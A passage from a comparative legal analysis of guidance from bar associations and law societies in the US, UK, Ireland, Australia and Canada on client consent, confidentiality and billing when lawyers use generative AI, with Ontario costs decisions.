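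The two opinions contradict each other less than commentators suggest, because the ABA's "may be unreasonable" and Virginia's "not per se unreasonable" can both be true of the same fee. But under the ABA's approach, a lawyer who keeps the old price after a large saving in time needs a good reason, while in Virginia a complaint based only on that saving would probably fail.

The Daily Record (2025), a Maryland newspaper, noted in August 2025 that Virginia's conclusion differed from the ABA's and that Maryland's ethics committees had not yet given a view on billing for AI. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* praises the ABA's guidance on confidentiality but says the opinion "misfires" on fees. Bays, an Oklahoma state bar adviser, called the Virginia opinion timely and thoughtful in *Virginia's New Ethics Guidance*, but noted that it applies only to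 Virginia lawyers. North Carolina's opinion lets lawyers charge a flat fee for documents they draft with AI if the client agrees and the fee is not clearly excessive, which is closer to Virginia's position than to the ABA's.

American courts have so far given little help in choosing between the two ethics opinions. The October 2026 appeal over AI and the winners' fees failed for lack of evidence. It also concerned what a losing party must pay, whereas both opinions are about what lawyers may charge their own clients.

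### Barristers in England and Wales

Barristers get guidance from the Bar Council, which represents them, and the Bar Standards Board (BSB), which regulates them. These bodies correspond roughly to the Law Society and the SRA.

The Bar Council's *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* (2024), last reviewed in November 2025, contains no rule on consent or billing. It tells barristers to be extremely vigilant about entering privileged or confidential information, and never to enter personal data. Taken literally, the ban on personal data would stop a barrister from using even a secure tool to summarise witness statements, which nearly always name living people. The document does not bind the Bar Standards Board or the Legal Ombudsman.

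The Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies*, in force since 18 May 2026, is more permissive. It rates general-purpose AI in a secure environment as likely to be medium risk and free tools as usually too risky for client work. It has no special consent rule for AI, but barristers' general confidentiality rule, rC15.5, allows disclosure with the client's informed consent. A barrister would need that consent to use an insecure tool.

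Barristers must tell clients about AI if it materially affects the nature or scope of the service. The BSB says this is likely if AI is an integral part of the work, or if another party will process the client's data. The second example is very broad because nearly every online AI tool sends data to another company. Elsewhere the BSB says barristers may not need to mention minor editing of non-sensitive documents that contain no details of the case. A careful barrister would probably disclose any use that involves the client's papers, but not spell-checking.

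The BSB also treats every use of AI, even for administration, as outsourcing, which makes barristers responsible for the provider. They must make sure that the provider keeps the client's information confidential and processes personal data only as instructed. North Carolina makes the same comparison but uses it to require client consent.

Neither body covers charges for AI-assisted work. Barristers often agree one fee for preparing and attending a hearing, so the question of hours saved may come up less often than for solicitors. A barrister who charges by the hour has the same duty of honesty as a solicitor.

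### Scotland and Ireland

The Law Society of Scotland's *Guide to Generative AI* takes the position on consent closest to the practice note's. Scottish solicitors who use AI without entering personal, confidential or sensitive client information need not tell the client or get consent unless the client's terms require it. Solicitors should never enter such information into a public tool, but they may enter it into a private one if the provider has agreed to keep it confidential, the security is adequate, and nobody uses the information to train models outside the firm.

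One of the Scottish conditions is that only the firm should be able to access the information, and according to another passage, the vendor should not have access. Many business accounts would not meet this condition if it is read literally, because the provider's staff can sometimes see stored data. A firm could meet it by running its own model, or perhaps through an agreement that the provider stores nothing.

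The Scottish guide goes further when AI replaces part of a lawyer's work. In its example, a solicitor uses AI to review a large set of documents and advises only on the problems it finds, without anyone reading the whole set. The solicitor cannot know what the system missed. Whether or not the tool is secure, they should tell the client about this, make clear what the firm has agreed to check, and consider whether they need consent and whether they have outsourced the work.

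Many Scottish engagement letters already say that the firm may use outside IT suppliers. The Law Society of Scotland thinks this wording may technically cover generative AI but advises firms to mention AI by name. It says that fairness requires solicitors to tell clients when AI materially affects the cost of their services. It also says that fees must be fair and reasonable, but does not specify how much using AI should reduce them.

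The Law Society of Ireland's *Use of generative artificial intelligence* is less demanding. It suggests that solicitors consider mentioning AI in their terms, but finds no general duty to disclose its use unless someone asks. It compares AI to a firm's IT maintenance, which clients do not normally expect to hear about. That comparison works for a tool that corrects grammar, but is less convincing for one that selects which of a client's documents a lawyer will read, because that selection can affect the advice and IT maintenance usually does not.

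Irish solicitors still need appropriate safeguards before they enter client data into an AI tool, such as a contract that requires the provider to keep the data confidential and not store it. They also need the other party's express consent to record a video call. EU law may require disclosure in some cases, but the guidance leaves this for separate treatment. The guidance's main text does not discuss fees.

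Northern Ireland appears stricter about tools from outside suppliers. The Law Society of Northern Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence* tells solicitors not to give confidential information to an AI that their firm does not directly manage. It allows privileged material in secure systems that have the right policies and procedures. "Directly manage" may therefore include a properly controlled business account, but the wording is unclear.

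### Australia and British Columbia

The Law Society of NSW's *A solicitor's guide to responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2026) comes nearest to requiring consent for every use. It advises firms to "ensure your client is aware and approves" of generative AI in their legal services before adopting a tool, with no exception for secure systems. However, this advice appears in a list of considerations that "may help" firms decide whether a use is appropriate, and an earlier passage says only that it may be appropriate to tell clients about AI used for research. A solicitor in New South Wales would be safest to ask, but not asking would not automatically be misconduct.

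Part of this caution may come from the guide's claim that generative AI learns from the information users enter and then discloses it to other users. Many business tools do not work that way, and under the guide, firms can still use AI with confidential information if they do not disclose it externally.

The New South Wales guide gives an example of time-based billing in which a firm uses AI to prepare a contract in half the usual time, and says the saving should appear in the client's bill. It then says more generally that if AI makes legal services more efficient, "this needs to be reflected in what is charged to clients", a statement that is not limited to hourly billing. Together with the state's legal requirement that costs be fair, reasonable and proportionate, it suggests that a firm could not simply keep a £3,000 fixed fee after the work had fallen to 3.5 hours.

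The Queensland Law Society's *No.37 Artificial Intelligence in Legal Practice* calls for solicitors to tell clients about AI where feasible, instead of getting their approval. The duty becomes stricter as AI contributes more to the work. Naming the firm's tools in the engagement letter will often be enough. If AI will do a large amount of work that people would normally do by hand, solicitors should also tell the client what data the AI will receive and how the firm will manage the risks.

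Queensland has the most detailed billing guidance of the law societies compared here. Lawyers may not increase a time entry to match the time the work would have taken manually, and the guidance states that under time billing the saving belongs to the client. Annual or per-user licence fees are overheads that firms cannot pass on. A fee for using the tool on one matter can be a disbursement, preferably one provided for in the costs agreement. A Queensland firm would therefore have to recover a subscription through its ordinary fees, whereas an English firm might be able to agree a separate charge.

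The Queensland Law Society suggests fixed or mixed fees for work with a large AI component, partly because hourly billing gives firms little reason to invest in efficiency. Time remains one factor in deciding whether a fixed fee is fair and reasonable. The Society advises firms that charge a substantial fee for work finished in seconds to keep records of what the AI system costs to run. Queensland's position is between those of the ABA and Virginia, because a firm may keep some of the saving but should be ready to justify it.

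The Law Society of British Columbia's *Guidance on Professional Responsibility and Generative AI* dates from October 2023, and some of it is outdated, such as its use of Google's Bard as an example. Its preferred approach is for lawyers to remove confidential details before using AI. If they cannot, they may seek the client's consent. Consent must be voluntary, fully informed and recorded in writing, and the client must have enough time to make a genuine decision. The guidance also calls it prudent to tell clients how the firm uses AI, both generally and on their own files. It raises but does not answer the question of what a fair price would be for work that AI completes in a fraction of the time.

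### Canadian judges and research that took too long

An Ontario judge had already given part of an answer in *Cass v 1410088 Ontario Inc* (2018), where the winning side in an injury claim asked the loser to pay its legal costs. Justice Whitten objected to several items, including a charge for legal research. He said that outside research had been unnecessary, and that AI would no doubt have significantly reduced the lawyers' preparation time.

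The decision is unusual because the judge compared the bill with the work of a hypothetical lawyer who used AI. Most professional guidance considers only how long the actual lawyer took. In the Patents Court case mentioned earlier, Mr Justice Richards refused to cut a budget on similar grounds. But the Ontario judge had other reasons for reducing the costs, so it is unclear how much weight his remark about AI carries. He also made it four years before ChatGPT appeared, when few lawyers had AI research tools.

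In *Drummond v Cadillac Fairview*, another Ontario decision from 2018, the losing party objected to paying for computer-assisted legal research. Justice Perell allowed the charge, calling such research a necessity of modern practice, and said he expected and encouraged further advances in AI. Together, the two cases suggest that an Ontario court may allow the cost of a sensible research tool and question the hours of a lawyer who does not use one. But both decided what one side should pay the other, so they do not directly limit what lawyers may charge their own clients.

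### Why the answers differ, and where the practice note fits

The consent rules differ partly because they protect different things. A rule that treats consent as an exception to the duty of confidentiality depends on where the client's information goes, while one that protects the client's right to decide how a lawyer does the work depends on how much of that work AI does.

Suppose a firm runs a model on its own computers and uses it to review 5,000 contracts, and lawyers read only the 200 it marks as risky. No information leaves the firm, so a rule based only on confidentiality would not require consent. North Carolina would probably require consent because the firm has handed over substantive work, and Scotland would at least expect the firm to tell the client. In the opposite case, a lawyer pastes one confidential sentence into a free chatbot to correct the grammar. AI contributes almost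 nothing to the advice, but the lawyer needs consent under the ABA's rule if the chatbot learns from what users enter.

Most of the bodies use confidentiality to decide when a lawyer needs consent, and the importance of AI's role to decide when the client should be told. New South Wales gives more weight to the client's choice than most, and Ireland gives it less.

By Rose's account, the practice note is close to the Scottish and ABA positions, because the Law Society expects specific consent mainly for uses that could breach confidentiality. The note adds a duty to make sure clients understand where AI will be used in their matter, which is more than Ireland asks for. In the case of the 5,000 contracts, an English firm would probably have to tell the client that lawyers had read only 200 of them, but would not need consent merely because it had used AI. By 2024 the ABA required consent mainly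 for tools that learn from client information, so the two bodies are now closer than the Law Society's 2021 principles suggested.

The bodies mostly agree on fees when lawyers charge by time. They differ on how much the hours should matter when the parties have agreed a price for the whole job. The ABA and New South Wales give the hours considerable weight, Queensland treats them as one factor that the firm should be able to account for, and Virginia gives them the least weight.

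The practice note's billing rule covers only time-based fees, so an English firm that agrees a fixed fee of £3,000 for the supply contract is in much the same position as a firm in Virginia. A client in New South Wales who was charged the same fee could object that the firm had kept the whole saving, but a written fixed-fee agreement would make that objection harder in England.
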